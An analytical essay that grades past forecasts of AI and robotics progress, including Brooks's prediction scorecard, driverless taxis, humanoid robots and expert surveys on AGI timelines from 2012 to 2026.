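Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a related puzzle in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers can match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts far more easily than they can match a one-year-old at perceiving things and moving about. He attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built elaborate machinery for these skills that works without our noticing. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people do it slowly and badly, so their performance is easier for a machine to match.

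Another explanation is a shortage of training data. People have written down trillions of words of reasoning, but hardly anyone has recorded the forces on their fingertips while buttoning a shirt. The shortage could end fairly quickly if companies collected enough data. Brooks doubts they will soon, because he thinks they are collecting the wrong kind and trying to learn the wrong thing from it.

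The paradox has held up well. In November 2026, as Marcus described, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. Four months earlier, Brooks wrote that he knew of no plausible demonstration of a robot carrying a parcel from a van to the inside of a front door, which a nine-year-old can do if the parcel is light.

But Moravec's paradox is about which abilities come first and gives no dates. Moravec himself expected in 1988 that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years. Anyone who accepted the paradox in 2014 should have expected machines to do office work long before housework. The paradox was therefore a poor reason to think that AI for intellectual work was far off.

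### How Brooks keeps score

Brooks (2019) explains in *predictions scorecard* how he dates and grades his predictions. For each event he gave a year before which it would not happen ("no earlier than"), a year by which it would happen ("by"), or both. "Not in my lifetime" meant not before 2050, when he will be 95. The three tables, on cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight, have 43 rows in total. He colours a date green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic.

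A no-earlier-than prediction earns a green if nothing happens before its date, so a prediction of teleportation no earlier than 2020 would have earned one. Brooks noticed this problem and wrote in 2019 that he might later add a pale blue for events that still hadn't happened years after their dates. His "by" dates are a harder test because delay can prove them wrong, and he has missed several by being too optimistic. For example, he expected tourist flights to the edge of space at least weekly by 2026, but both companies in that business have paused their flights.

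In July 2026, Brooks also graded seven predictions before they were due, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026). Only three are about what AI systems or robots can do. The other four are about electric car sales, bans on human drivers and spaceflight, so getting them right is little evidence of good judgement about AI.

The table compares his verdicts on the main AI and robot predictions with the marks a stricter grader might give in December 2026.

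| Prediction | Date | Brooks's verdict | Stricter mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi in one major city, with free choice of stops | Not before 2032 | Looks achieved in 2024, but people help remotely | Failed, if remote help is allowed |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Right, decided early | Not yet decidable |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open, with very slow progress | Not yet decidable |
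| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any home | Not before 2026 | No demonstration yet | Held |
| Robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks | Not before 2028 | Right, decided early | Not yet decidable, but likely to hold |
| Robot that delivers parcels inside the door | Demonstration not before 2025, use not before 2028 | Right, decided early | Held for the demonstration, not yet decidable for use |
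| Conversational agent with long-term context | In use by 2025 | Too optimistic | Held in part |
| "Next big thing" beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Right: language models | Not yet decidable |

In January 2026, Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up well but that overall he had been "a little too optimistic". That assessment is fair for robots but less fair for cars and AI software.

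### Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs by far the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Brooks (2025) conceded in January that its San Francisco service looked and felt like the one he had predicted for 2032 at the earliest. But he gave it a new grade, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that seem to match a prediction while relying on people the public doesn't see.

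Waymo does rely on such people. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote staff respond when a car sends a request for help, and can tell it, for example, to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers who find jobs on an app called Honk earn around $20 for small fixes, such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. Brooks has cited reports that a remote worker gives a car advice every mile or two, but the companies do not publish the rate.

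A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed the weakness of this arrangement. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but some stopped first and sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe. So many requests arrived together that staff fell behind. Waiting cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. Waymo later said it would change the software so that cars could act more decisively in a power cut.

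Brooks objected to remote help before Waymo succeeded. He wrote in his 2019 scorecard that "driverless" meant no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". Waymo's remote staff don't operate the cars in the usual sense, though, because they only give advice and the car does its own steering and braking. In July 2026 Brooks decided to accept Waymo's kind of service for his prediction about 50 cities, which made that prediction easier to disprove. His clearest case of too much pessimism is his prediction of 2032, which was eight years too late if the same service counts there too.

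Brooks may also have decided too soon that Waymo would not reach 50 cities by the end of 2027. He expected it to go from five cities to ten in 2026 and doubted that it could then grow fivefold in 2027. His estimate was out of date within six weeks, and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that the company had reached 14 cities by 2 September. If Waymo keeps adding nine cities every eight months, it will have about 32 at the end of 2027 and Brooks will be right. If it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will pass 50 that summer. The slower path seems more likely because every new city needs vehicles, depots and staff.

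Waymo's service is now more than a demonstration. It gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), compared with about 4 million rides in the whole of 2024. In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). But its cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, and remote staff cost money too. In January 2025 Brooks gave Waymo two years to show that it could expand fast enough while getting close to a profit. It has expanded fast enough, but it is not yet clear whether it is close to a profit.

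Brooks's scepticism about driverless cars still looks much better than the carmakers' forecasts. But driverless taxis don't fit the wider argument about bodies well. The cars now handle most of the seeing and moving that Moravec thought so hard, and people step in mainly when a situation is unusual. Handling those situations is closer to the common-sense problem that Marcus described.

### Hands, homes and care

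Driving needs only three controls, for steering, power and brakes. Brooks points out that a humanoid robot has around 80 joints and also has to keep its balance. His predictions about humanoid robots have held up best.

The only kind of robot hand that has improved a lot since 2018 is the suction gripper, which warehouses use to pick packages out of jumbled piles. Its soft plastic cup bends to fit whatever it touches, so the robot only has to choose a good spot from a camera image. By contrast, a person turning a key or holding several small objects in one hand constantly adjusts the force of each finger by touch, and Brooks finds that learning methods have not sped up progress on robot hands that can do this.

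Homes are hard for similar reasons. Amazon's Astro and Matic's robot vacuum navigate well indoors, but neither can manage a step. The humanoids that dance and somersault in videos have practised on those exact floors. However, in April 2025 the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence showed wheeled robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, which suggests that learned skills can carry over to new rooms. These robots still rolled over level floors, so they did not meet Brooks's description of a machine that copes with steps and clutter in almost any home.

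A robot that cares for the elderly must also be strong enough to hold a person up, which usually makes it heavy enough to injure them if it falls. The standard safety device on industrial robots is a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a robot that needs power to stay upright would fall if someone pressed it. Brooks knew of a few laboratories that had shown robots doing single care tasks, but of no robot that worked "again and again". In 2018 he hoped that governments would fund the basic research, because many countries will soon have too few young people to look after the old. He now says this hope was far too optimistic.

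Brooks sells robots that compete with humanoids for some of the same money, so his low opinion of them needs independent support. Some leaders of humanoid companies provide it. In December 2025 The Wall Street Journal quoted several of them trying to lower expectations, including one who compared today's machines to Apple's Newton, a hand-held computer that failed in the 1990s. The AI100 report's assessment of embodied AI also supports his view.

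If Brooks's rule of thumb is right, even a convincing demonstration could come decades before reliable use. He thinks a robot technology needs at least ten years after its first laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and another ten for each additional nine of reliability. A robot that makes 1,000 movements a day with 99.9% reliability averages one mistake a day. At 99.99% it averages one every ten days, which might be acceptable for folding towels but not for lifting a patient. Waymo's timeline fits the rule reasonably well, since Brooks rode in one of its early cars on a motorway in 2012 and its service opened to everyone in San Francisco in 2024.

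The rule comes from decades in which people did all the engineering. AI systems that can write control software and run simulations might speed up development, though someone would still have to build the machines and test them on real stairs. Brooks does not expect much from this, and has predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

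### Talking machines and the end of deep learning

Brooks's record on software is weaker. In 2018 he predicted that by 2025 people would be using a conversational agent that kept track of long-term context and did not fall into obvious patterns. He now marks this as too optimistic, but "held in part" would be fairer. He wrote that language models met the second condition in 2023 but have no lasting memory beyond the text they are given. However, ChatGPT has saved facts about its users since 2024 and has drawn on earlier conversations since 2025. These features put old text back into the prompt, so they fall short of the memory for events that Brooks wants, but they do carry context from one month to the next.

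Brooks graded himself more generously on deep learning. He predicted that by 2020 the popular press would run stories saying its era was over. He also predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from work that researchers had already published. He counts language models as a success on the second prediction, because they became famous in 2023 and the key paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, dates from June 2017. But language models are a form of deep learning. The paper describes a new way to arrange a deep network, and Brooks explains in the same scorecard that language models are built from such networks with many more layers. A replacement could still appear before the end of 2027, but the expectation behind both predictions, that deep learning was close to its limits, was wrong.

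The table's omissions are more important than either of these. None of its 14 rows on robots and AI covers writing software, passing professional exams or proving theorems. Brooks admits that he had "no idea" language models were coming. For general ability, he listed an AI system at the level of a mouse (no earlier than 2030), a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog (2048) and one that understands people as a six-year-old does (not before 2050). Brooks assumed that machines would follow roughly the order in which evolution produced such minds, but AI systems were doing research mathematics before anyone had built one at the level of a mouse.

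The inference that AI would need a body to gain general ability has therefore held up badly. Language models learned about the world from the enormous amount written by people who do have bodies. A defender of Brooks can fairly say that this knowledge is secondhand and has gaps wherever people seldom write things down, such as how tightly to grip a wet glass. That is a good explanation of why robots lag behind, but it gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at law or programming, where most of what matters is already in text.

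Brooks gave a more general reason for expecting a long wait in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*. He compared AI to aircraft and placed human-level intelligence on the Moon. A century of better aircraft would never get anyone there, because the journey needs rockets. In his analogy, nobody yet knows how strong the gravity is either. He wrote that his forecasts were usually ten or twenty times longer than those of the next most pessimistic expert, and acknowledged that he held the belief before he found the analogy. The analogy explains his view clearly but doesn't support it, because people disagree about whether present methods are aircraft or rockets.

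### From ability to use

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (August 2026) extended the argument from robots to technology in general. New research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, but excitement about them can spread within months. Software then usually needs twenty years or more to come into wide use, even though copies cost nothing, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping the economy takes over fifty years. Brooks thinks people make bad forecasts because they see how fast excitement spreads and expect the rest to happen as quickly.

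Brooks's examples are good. Linux, a free operating system, appeared in 1991, and Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Electric cars show how slowly even a finished product can spread. In 2018 people told Brooks he was too pessimistic for predicting that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. In 2025 their share was below 8.5%.

AI has not followed Brooks's timetable in every respect. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, less than four years after it launched ChatGPT and far sooner than twenty years. When a commenter suggested that the cycles might be getting shorter, Brooks replied that everyone makes this mistake, but he did not discuss those numbers. His argument is stronger for businesses, which have to change how they work before they gain much from AI.

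Surveys show this difference between trying AI and depending on it. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 2026). About a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 37% of companies saw any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, at the low end of its recent range, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

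These figures could mean that businesses are slow to adopt a capable technology or that the technology is not yet capable enough. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) helps to separate these explanations because it tests whether AI systems can complete whole jobs without any company having to reorganise. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, game design and data analysis. Half of them had taken a professional more than about 11 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The index excludes physical work and jobs that require talking to the client.

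In October 2025 the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, and many of its failures were basic, such as corrupted files or missing parts. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra. The best system still fails on most of the projects, but such a large jump in 13 months is hard to fit into any of Brooks's time scales.

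The higher success rate can make it worthwhile for a customer to try AI before hiring a person. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a job, while an AI attempt and a careful check of the result cost $40 together. If the attempt fails, the customer still has to pay the freelancer. At the 2025 success rate, trying AI first costs an average of $40 + 0.975 × $200 = $235, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. At the 2026 rate, it costs $40 + 0.587 × $200, or about $157. The saving disappears if checking is expensive or if the customer can't tell good work from bad, and both are common in medicine and engineering.

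Businesses may also have to reorganise before they benefit much from AI. The economic historian Paul David described how American factories began installing electric motors in the 1890s but at first used them only to turn the long shafts that steam engines had turned. Large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged their buildings. If AI follows that pattern, the productivity figures for 2026 are a poor measure of what it can do.

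Brooks's claim about slow adoption has therefore held for businesses and the economy, but not for the number of people who use AI. It can't support a late date for general AI, because a machine could be capable of most intellectual work years before most employers let it do that work. Better models will raise the score on the Remote Labor Index, but the pace of adoption depends at least as much on who is liable for mistakes, how well firms can check the work and whether managers want to change how they run things.

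## What surveyed researchers and optimists forecast in the same years

Brooks was, by his own account, far more pessimistic than any other expert. Most other sceptics held views much closer to their colleagues', so it is hard to judge their errors without knowing how accurate everyone else's forecasts were. If sceptics got half their forecasts wrong and optimists got a quarter wrong, readers should have listened to the optimists, but if both got half wrong, the subject was hard to forecast.

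Sceptics also appealed to the opinion of other researchers. Scott Alexander complained on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2017 about how often he heard that no serious AI researcher saw any chance of human-level intelligence before 2050. This argument assumes that experts expect a long wait and that their forecasts are reliable. Surveys can test the first assumption, and how well the same experts predicted nearer events gives some idea of whether to trust the second.

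### Two polls and a quarrel

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Each person gave the years by which the chance of such machines would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. These are the median answers:

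| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

The philosophy conference had invited Hubert Dreyfus to give a keynote, and many of its participants distrusted grand claims about AI. Even so, the participants' median date was only eight years later than that of people who wanted to build AGI. A third of all respondents thought work on systems with bodies would contribute a lot, but this group did not expect a longer wait than the others.

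The most cited authors thought human-level AI was probably decades away, so the sceptics' premise was right about the typical expert. But these authors' median answer gave it a 10% chance by 2024, which is very different from no chance before 2050. The medians leave out people who answered "never", though only 7 of 170 did so for the 50% date. The low response rate among the most cited authors is a bigger problem, because the views of the 71 who did not respond are unknown.

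Etzioni wanted better evidence than this, so in March 2016 he had the AAAI, the main American AI society, send 193 of its fellows a one-question survey. It asked when "we" would achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it. According to AI Impacts, 80 fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never".

Dafoe and Russell objected that the poll had not asked about threats. They also argued that its results agreed with Bostrom's, and Müller and Bostrom's figures support that second claim. The most cited authors gave human-level AI an even chance by 2050, and superintelligence only an even chance of following within 30 years. Anyone with those views would have ticked "more than 25 years", which covers both 2042 and 2400. The poll also gave the fellows no way to say how sure they were. Dafoe and Russell added that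 Etzioni could just as well have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

They also pointed out that Bostrom *had* asked about harm. More than half of the most cited authors who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. Etzioni answered that both sides wanted to rely on data and that time would tell.

Dafoe and Russell answered confident denials by citing the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. The example is a good warning against saying "never", but one famous mistake is little evidence of how often such denials are wrong.

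### One survey, two dates 75 years apart

Later in 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. This sample was more typical of the field than Müller and Bostrom's, and the definition was stricter, requiring machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast was a 50% chance of this by 2061.

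Some of the researchers got a different version of the question. They first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated, and finally estimated when machines could replace all occupations. Their combined forecast for all occupations was 2136. This makes little sense, because a machine that can do every task can do every job, so the date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks.

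The survey also varied whether people gave a year for a fixed probability or a probability for a fixed year. The median answers come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016):

| Machines can do | Wait until the chance is 50% | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 40 years | 10% |
| Every occupation | 90 years | 0.01% |

The probabilities in the last column differ by a factor of a thousand. Even on the question about tasks, people who gave a year for a 50% chance put it 40 years away, while people who gave a probability for 40 years answered only 30%.

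Grace and colleagues did not find out why the answers differed so much. Perhaps thinking about a surgeon's working day makes the difficulties more vivid than the phrase "every task" does. A sceptic could cite the survey's date of 2136, and an optimist could cite its 10% chance by 2026.

The researchers also disagreed more than they realised. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task in about 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Yet more than half guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher. The premise that experts expected a long wait was therefore true of the median forecast, but there was no consensus among the experts.

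### How the 32 milestones turned out

Nobody can grade the main forecasts yet, but the 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. Each researcher received four of the tasks at random.

Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the list in June 2023, using the median year for an even chance of success. He counted six tasks that came early and six that came late, and found no consistent bias. Three and a half years later, a reasonable grading looks like this:

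| Result by December 2026 | Number | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 8 | Writing simple Python programs, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no agreed answer, explaining a game program's moves, transcribing speech, showing a filmed scene from a new angle, the Putnam mathematics contest, publishable theorems |
| Within about a year | 6 | Grouping unfamiliar images, sorting long lists, answering simple factual questions, school history essays, poker, ordinary translation |
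| Late | 6 | Telephone banking, StarCraft from video, Angry Birds, Atari games after 20 minutes' practice, Go after 50,000 games, folding laundry |
| No clear result | 10 | Includes building any Lego set, imitating a Taylor Swift song and reading aloud well enough to fool an expert |
| Not yet due | 2 | Translating a newly discovered language, writing a best-selling novel |

The early tasks mostly involve language, code and mathematics, while the late ones mostly require a robot or learning a game from little practice. This pattern fits Moravec's paradox and Marcus's complaint that learning machines need too much data, so those two ideas predicted the order of events better than the date of general AI.

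The researchers made their biggest errors in mathematics. They expected a machine to match the best contestants in the Putnam, a North American mathematics competition for undergraduates, in 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's contest, in which the best student scored 90. The researchers expected a machine to produce publishable theorems in 2066. OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026 largely met that description 40 years early, although the survey also required the machine to think of the theorems, and people had chosen the problems for OpenAI's manuscripts.

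The size of these errors doesn't show that the researchers were generally too pessimistic. A task they expected in 2020 could arrive at most four years early, while one they expected in 2066 could arrive decades early. Some of the late tasks also still haven't been achieved, so those errors may grow much larger.

The games are also hard to grade because respondents forecast what a laboratory *could* do, and a grader sees only what laboratories have done. DeepMind's StarCraft program reached the top league of human players in 2019 without meeting the survey's conditions, and the company then moved on to other projects. Laboratories have little reason to spend a year on Angry Birds. Laundry is better evidence, because a robot that folded it as quickly and neatly as a shop assistant would make a lot of money, and no company has publicly shown one.

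The researchers were also overconfident. Those who gave years put a 90% chance on AI being able to do laundry by 2026, which was too optimistic, and only a 10% chance on it succeeding at the Putnam contest by 2031, which was too pessimistic. Colleagues who gave probabilities put laundry at 55% by 2026, so the wording of the question affected forecasts for small tasks too.

### The same questions six years later

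For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median answer in 2016 was exactly ten years. This suggests that many researchers were expressing a feeling that the task was moderately hard rather than estimating a date. Alexander suspected something similar when he compared the answers with those from the 2022 repeat of the survey.

The 2022 researchers did much worse on the tasks that he could grade. AI did nine tasks earlier than they expected and none later, and they had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being done so early. AI had done some of them before the survey. For example, the researchers expected a program to play poker at championship level in 2027, but one had done it in 2019. ChatGPT completed five tasks about three months after the survey closed, and the researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

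Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. Alexander suggests that this is because "six years away" is a comfortable answer whenever somebody asks. If the event happens seven years after the first survey, its respondents seem perceptive, while people who gave the same answer six years later seem foolish. Some of the 2016 survey's accuracy may therefore have been luck.

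But the researchers had revised their mathematics forecasts a great deal, moving the Putnam contest from 2051 to 2027 and publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037. Alexander treated these as outliers that distorted the average. They now look like the best revisions in the survey, because the Putnam result came only two years before the new date, and they show that researchers could learn from new evidence about at least some tasks.

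This record makes expert opinion weaker evidence that general AI was far off, so the fact that most researchers thought so was a poor reason to be confident. The record doesn't show that general AI was close, since people who misjudge their own field might err in either direction.

### From 2061 to 2047

Later surveys brought the date for general AI closer, though unevenly. The 2019 figure is from *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025).

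| Survey | Replies | What machines can do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 | Every task | 2061 |
| 2019 | Not given | Almost every task | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 | Every task | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Every task | 2047 |

Surveyed researchers' forecast for when AI could do all tasks moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the year after ChatGPT appeared. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that the 13-year shift was not caused by adding four publication venues to the original two, since researchers from both groups gave similar answers. The forecast date for all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116, but remained about 70 years later than the date for all tasks.

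Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected 33 of 39 tasks to be feasible within ten years. The exceptions included proving publishable theorems and solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward. Three years later, AI had helped solve two of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem.

People who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) got replies from only 15% of the authors with working email addresses, even with a $50 reward, and authors with more than 1,000 citations were about two-thirds as likely to take part as the average. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. If so, the median forecast for the whole field would be later than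 the published one.

The newest survey with dates is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and others answered it between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The panel's median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records on other questions, gave 2047.

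These dates apply only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On a rough calculation, that puts the panel's chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, rising to 50% in the late 2050s. The demanding definition and the many panelists who don't build AI may help explain why this seems surprisingly late when companies are already claiming AGI.

Wording can matter even more when people estimate the chances of unlikely events. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) describes an earlier survey by the institute that asked about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 750,000 times smaller when they answered in the form "1 in X".

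The panel's near-term forecasts have been too cautious about software. The evaluator METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete at a set success rate, based on how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert expected the best time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In an earlier round, the median expert had forecast a score of 14% in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

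The forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* did better, and their median forecast was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. Half of these forecasters, many of them early in their careers, expected human-level AI by 2030. The two groups answered different questions, so this is only weak evidence that people who expect AGI sooner are better judges of progress.

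### Kurzweil and Legg: dates still ahead

The best-known optimistic forecast is Kurzweil's date of 2029. He based it on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that growth stays exponential because a new technology takes over when an old one reaches its limit. He also relied on this idea in his reply to Allen and Greaves.

The premise has held so far for computing. The inference from cheaper computing to human-level AI held only in part, because higher spending and better training methods contributed at least as much. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes an older case that shows the danger of extrapolating. In the 1900s the American historian Henry Adams predicted from the growth of coal output that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Adams was wrong, though Kurzweil has far better data than he had.

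Kurzweil's forecast can't be judged until the end of 2029. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute conversations is encouraging for him, but his bet with Kapor requires two-hour interviews. His 1999 predictions had a mixed record, which is another reason for caution.

Shane Legg of DeepMind published his estimates as probabilities, which makes them easier to grade fairly. In 2011 he gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. At the end of that year he wrote on his blog that 2025 was the most likely year. By most definitions AGI did not arrive in 2018 or 2025, but neither miss counts much against him, because he thought 2018 unlikely and gave 2025 itself only a small probability.

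Legg later explained that he expected computing power and data to grow exponentially, which would make it worthwhile to invent algorithms that could use them. Both predictions have held up very well. His 50% date for AGI, 2028, is still two years away, so that forecast cannot be graded yet. Even if 2028 passes without AGI, that alone will not show he was wrong, since he gave it a 50% chance of taking longer. The year 2050 will be a much better test, because Legg gave only a 10% chance that AGI would take longer than that, while the most cited authors gave 50%.

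### Hinton and the carmakers: ability is not deployment

In November 2016, Hinton told hospitals to stop training radiologists because he expected deep learning to outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. This combines two forecasts, one about what machines can do and one about what hospitals will need.

The forecast about ability was partly right. By 2020 a Google system had beaten all six radiologists in a test on mammograms. But radiologists diagnose hundreds of conditions from many kinds of scan. In a 2025 test on 50 difficult cases, specialists got 83% right and the best general-purpose model got 30%, although a newer model reached 51% within months.

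The advice to hospitals was wrong. American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients and other doctors, supervise scans and take legal responsibility for a diagnosis. Doctors may also order more scans when reading them becomes quicker and cheaper. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

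Carmakers made a similar mistake about driverless cars. Nissan said in 2013 that it would sell several self-driving models by 2020. In 2016 Ford promised a ride service by 2021, using cars without steering wheels or pedals. General Motors planned a car without a steering wheel for 2019. None of the three companies did what it had planned. Ford shut its driverless car company, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024.

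Yet some driverless cars did exist by those dates. In October 2020, Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. A prediction only that a car would drive itself on some public streets by 2021 would have been right. The carmakers went wrong by treating this as nearly the same as a product they could sell widely. Even Waymo made this mistake in 2018, when it ordered up to 20,000 Jaguars and said that they could provide a million trips a day within a few years. Its California service averaged about 51,000 trips a day in September 2026.

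### Errors in each direction

Sorting the forecasts by what they were about shows a clearer pattern than sorting them by who made them.

| Forecast | About | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers: Putnam contest in 2051 | Ability, mathematics | Too pessimistic by 26 years |
| Researchers: simple Python programs in 2026 | Ability, code | Too pessimistic by 5 years |
| Researchers: folding laundry by 2022 | Ability, robots | Too optimistic |
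| Hinton: better than radiologists by 2026 | Ability, images | Held in part |
| Hinton: no need to train radiologists | Deployment | Too optimistic |
| Nissan, Ford and General Motors: driverless cars by 2019 to 2021 | Deployment | Too optimistic |
| Waymo: a million trips a day | Deployment | Too optimistic |
| Legg: even chance of AGI by 2028 | Ability, general | Not yet decidable |
| Kurzweil: passing for human by 2029 | Ability, conversation | Not yet decidable |

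Of the 32 milestone forecasts, 20 had a clear result. Eight of those were too pessimistic, six were too optimistic, and six were about right. The five company and hospital forecasts about deployment were all too optimistic, but they are famous partly because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often such forecasts go wrong. The milestones are a fairer sample because Grace and colleagues chose them before anyone knew the results.

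Ordinary researchers also made the sceptics' worst errors, which were about language, code and mathematics. Hofstadter was wrong about translation programs, and researchers who published at the best conferences in 2022 also failed to foresee what ChatGPT would do that autumn. Brooks's forecasts about robots and deployment were more accurate than those of both the researchers and the carmakers. The main error particular to the sceptics was that some confidently said human-level AI was centuries away, when the most cited people in the field thought there was an even chance of it by 2050.

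Current forecasts are at least as far apart. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. That milestone is narrower than the AGI in the expert panel's forecast, so both forecasts could be right. It also concerns ability within AI companies, so reaching it early would not show that forecasts like the carmakers' had become more reliable.

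## How the old arguments bear on the claims made today

The 2010s provide some evidence about which kinds of argument to trust when choosing between such forecasts. In the spring of 2026, the former journalist Dylan Matthews and the essayist Stefan Schubert each drew a lesson from the period that was unfavourable to the sceptics.

### Silence, speculation and trends

In 2015, Matthews reported for Vox on a conference of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. He was dismayed that so many of them were worried about AI, and wrote that speculation about a technology that didn't exist might lead a useful movement astray. In April 2026, he wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong.

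He blames two habits of thought. He had assumed that if AI was about to matter so much, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He also distrusted any argument that needed several leaps of imagination. He could take self-driving cars seriously, because companies were already testing them, but not a machine that could outsmart people.

Silence is evidence only if people would have spoken up had they seen something coming. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, finished two years before the conference, the most cited AI researchers gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2024, but they hadn't organised a public statement about it. Matthews was wrong to infer their opinion from their silence, and he could have learned it by asking them.

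His new rule, to trust the people who took AI seriously in 2015 "much, much more", is harder to defend. The people he remembers from the conference include a co-founder of Anthropic and the person responsible for Claude's personality, and he remembers them partly because their bets succeeded. He acknowledges that an earlier group of futurists, the Extropians, got a great deal wrong. He now works for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long funded work on AI risk. Cotra's median date of 2052 came from the same circle, and it relied on an estimate of progress in training methods that was far too low. These people were right that AI deserved attention early, but that does not mean they knew when or how it would arrive.

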